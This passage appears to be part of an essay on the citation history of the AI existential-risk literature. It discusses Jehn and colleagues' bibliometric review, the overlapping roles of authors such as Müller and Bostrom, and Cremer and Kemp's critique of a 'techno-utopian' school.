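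Jehn and colleagues found that the literature grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Such growth can make an old text look increasingly influential. If 5 of 10 papers cited it in 2010 and 15 of 150 did in 2023, its yearly citations would have tripled while the share of papers citing it fell from a half to a tenth.

The AI cluster shares many of its sources with Foundations, which the researchers attribute to the early scholars' particular interest in AI. But Foundations overlaps just as noticeably with the climate cluster. The researchers suspect that most newer areas cite the early texts for definitions. A climate scientist who cites Bostrom to define "existential risk" may have no opinion about superintelligent machines.

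The search was also limited to papers that used at least one of two phrases, so it could have missed papers central to Bostrom's argument, such as one on whether a superintelligence would keep its original goals.

Eric Schwitzgebel's count of citations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a different limitation. No work on AI risk reached the top 253, but only a handful of entries deal with AI, whereas a classic of ethics or logic may be relevant to dozens. Even if every entry on AI cited Bostrom's book, it would still be far behind those classics.

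### The same names in different roles

Jehn and colleagues also report that a small group of authors, mostly in the United States and Britain, wrote many of the articles. The history of the AI arguments fits this pattern, and the same people often appear as authors, editors and critics.

Müller is the clearest case. He edited the journal issue that contained Bostrom's 2012 article, worked with Bostrom on a survey of when experts expected human-level AI, co-wrote a criticism of the argument with Michael Cannon, and wrote the encyclopedia entry that explains it to newcomers. The existential risk section of his 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites seven works that he wrote, co-wrote or edited and six by Bostrom, counting their joint survey in both totals. The corresponding part of the 2020 text cited five of his and nine of Bostrom's. Some of this is natural in a small field,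 since leaving out his own relevant work would make the entry a poorer guide. But how often a name appears partly reflects Müller's career, so it is an imperfect measure of importance in the field.

Others also had more than one role. Awret helped plan the symposium on Chalmers's paper, introduced it and later reprinted the paper. Bringsjord attacked the singularity argument in that symposium and then presented it in an encyclopedia. Thorstad gave Carlsmith's argument the lowest probability of any reviewer and later co-edited the book containing its peer-reviewed version. Chalmers spoke about his paper at Oxford in May 2010, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010). The school housed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Armstrong worked.

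The people who study the field also belong to it. The reviews by Jehn's group and by ÓhÉigeartaigh cite each other. Luke Kemp, one of Jehn's co-authors, is one of the field's best-known internal critics.

### Whether one school dominates

Kemp made his criticism with Carla Zoe Cremer. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. They say it rests on three beliefs:

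- Transhumanism, which values the development of beings beyond present-day humans.
- Total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total amount of well-being.
- Strong longtermism, on which the far future should often decide what people do now.

The main evidence from citations is that two papers by Bostrom, from 2002 and 2013, had 1,046 citations between them, while rival frameworks had far fewer. These papers define existential risk but don't state the orthogonality thesis or the instrumental convergence thesis, so the figure suggests whose definition people use but doesn't show whose argument about AI they accept. Comparing it with the 427 citations for Chalmers doesn't make sense either, since the counts date from different years and the 1,046 may count papers that cite both of Bostrom's twice.

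The definition of existential catastrophe matters. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under Bostrom's definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years would still have suffered an existential catastrophe if they never developed advanced technology. Most people would find that strange. Someone who rejects the definition may also want to reconsider Carlsmith's sixth premise, that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, because he also has to say what counts as losing humanity's potential.

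The other premises depend much less on these values. A person who cares only about people alive today and has no interest in colonizing space still has reason to worry about a machine that would kill everyone. Whether such a machine would seek resources doesn't depend on whether utilitarianism is true. Cremer and Kemp are right that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. This shows that the field's moral assumptions are unusual, but it does not show that its predictions about machines are wrong.

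Cremer and Kemp also list the technological singularity among the ideas that the approach has influenced. It may have influenced later versions of the idea, but Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and Vernor Vinge wrote about the singularity in 1993. Both came before the early Bostrom papers to which Cremer and Kemp trace the field.

Critics seem to have helped spread the proponents' formulations of these arguments. Bostrom co-wrote only one of the seven reference works in the table, and that chapter names neither of his theses. Bringsjord, who thought the singularity argument failed, set it out in numbered premises in an encyclopedia. Müller, who thinks Bostrom's case confuses two senses of "intelligence", printed the orthogonality thesis in full. Thorstad's papers against the power-seeking argument use Carlsmith's list of premises. Critics need a definite argument to criticise,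 and if others already recognise it, they don't have to explain why they chose it.

Cremer and Kemp could accept all of this and reply that it helps their case. If even the sceptics spend their time on Bostrom's theses and Carlsmith's premises, then one approach determines what the disagreement is about. A philosopher who writes a paper denying that superintelligent machines would seek power has less time to examine Atoosa Kasirzadeh's alternative, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. That reply is plausible, but a count of citations can't test it. One would have to sort the citations by whether the writer accepts the argument, rejects it or only mentions it, and then count how many of the critics also develop an alternative.
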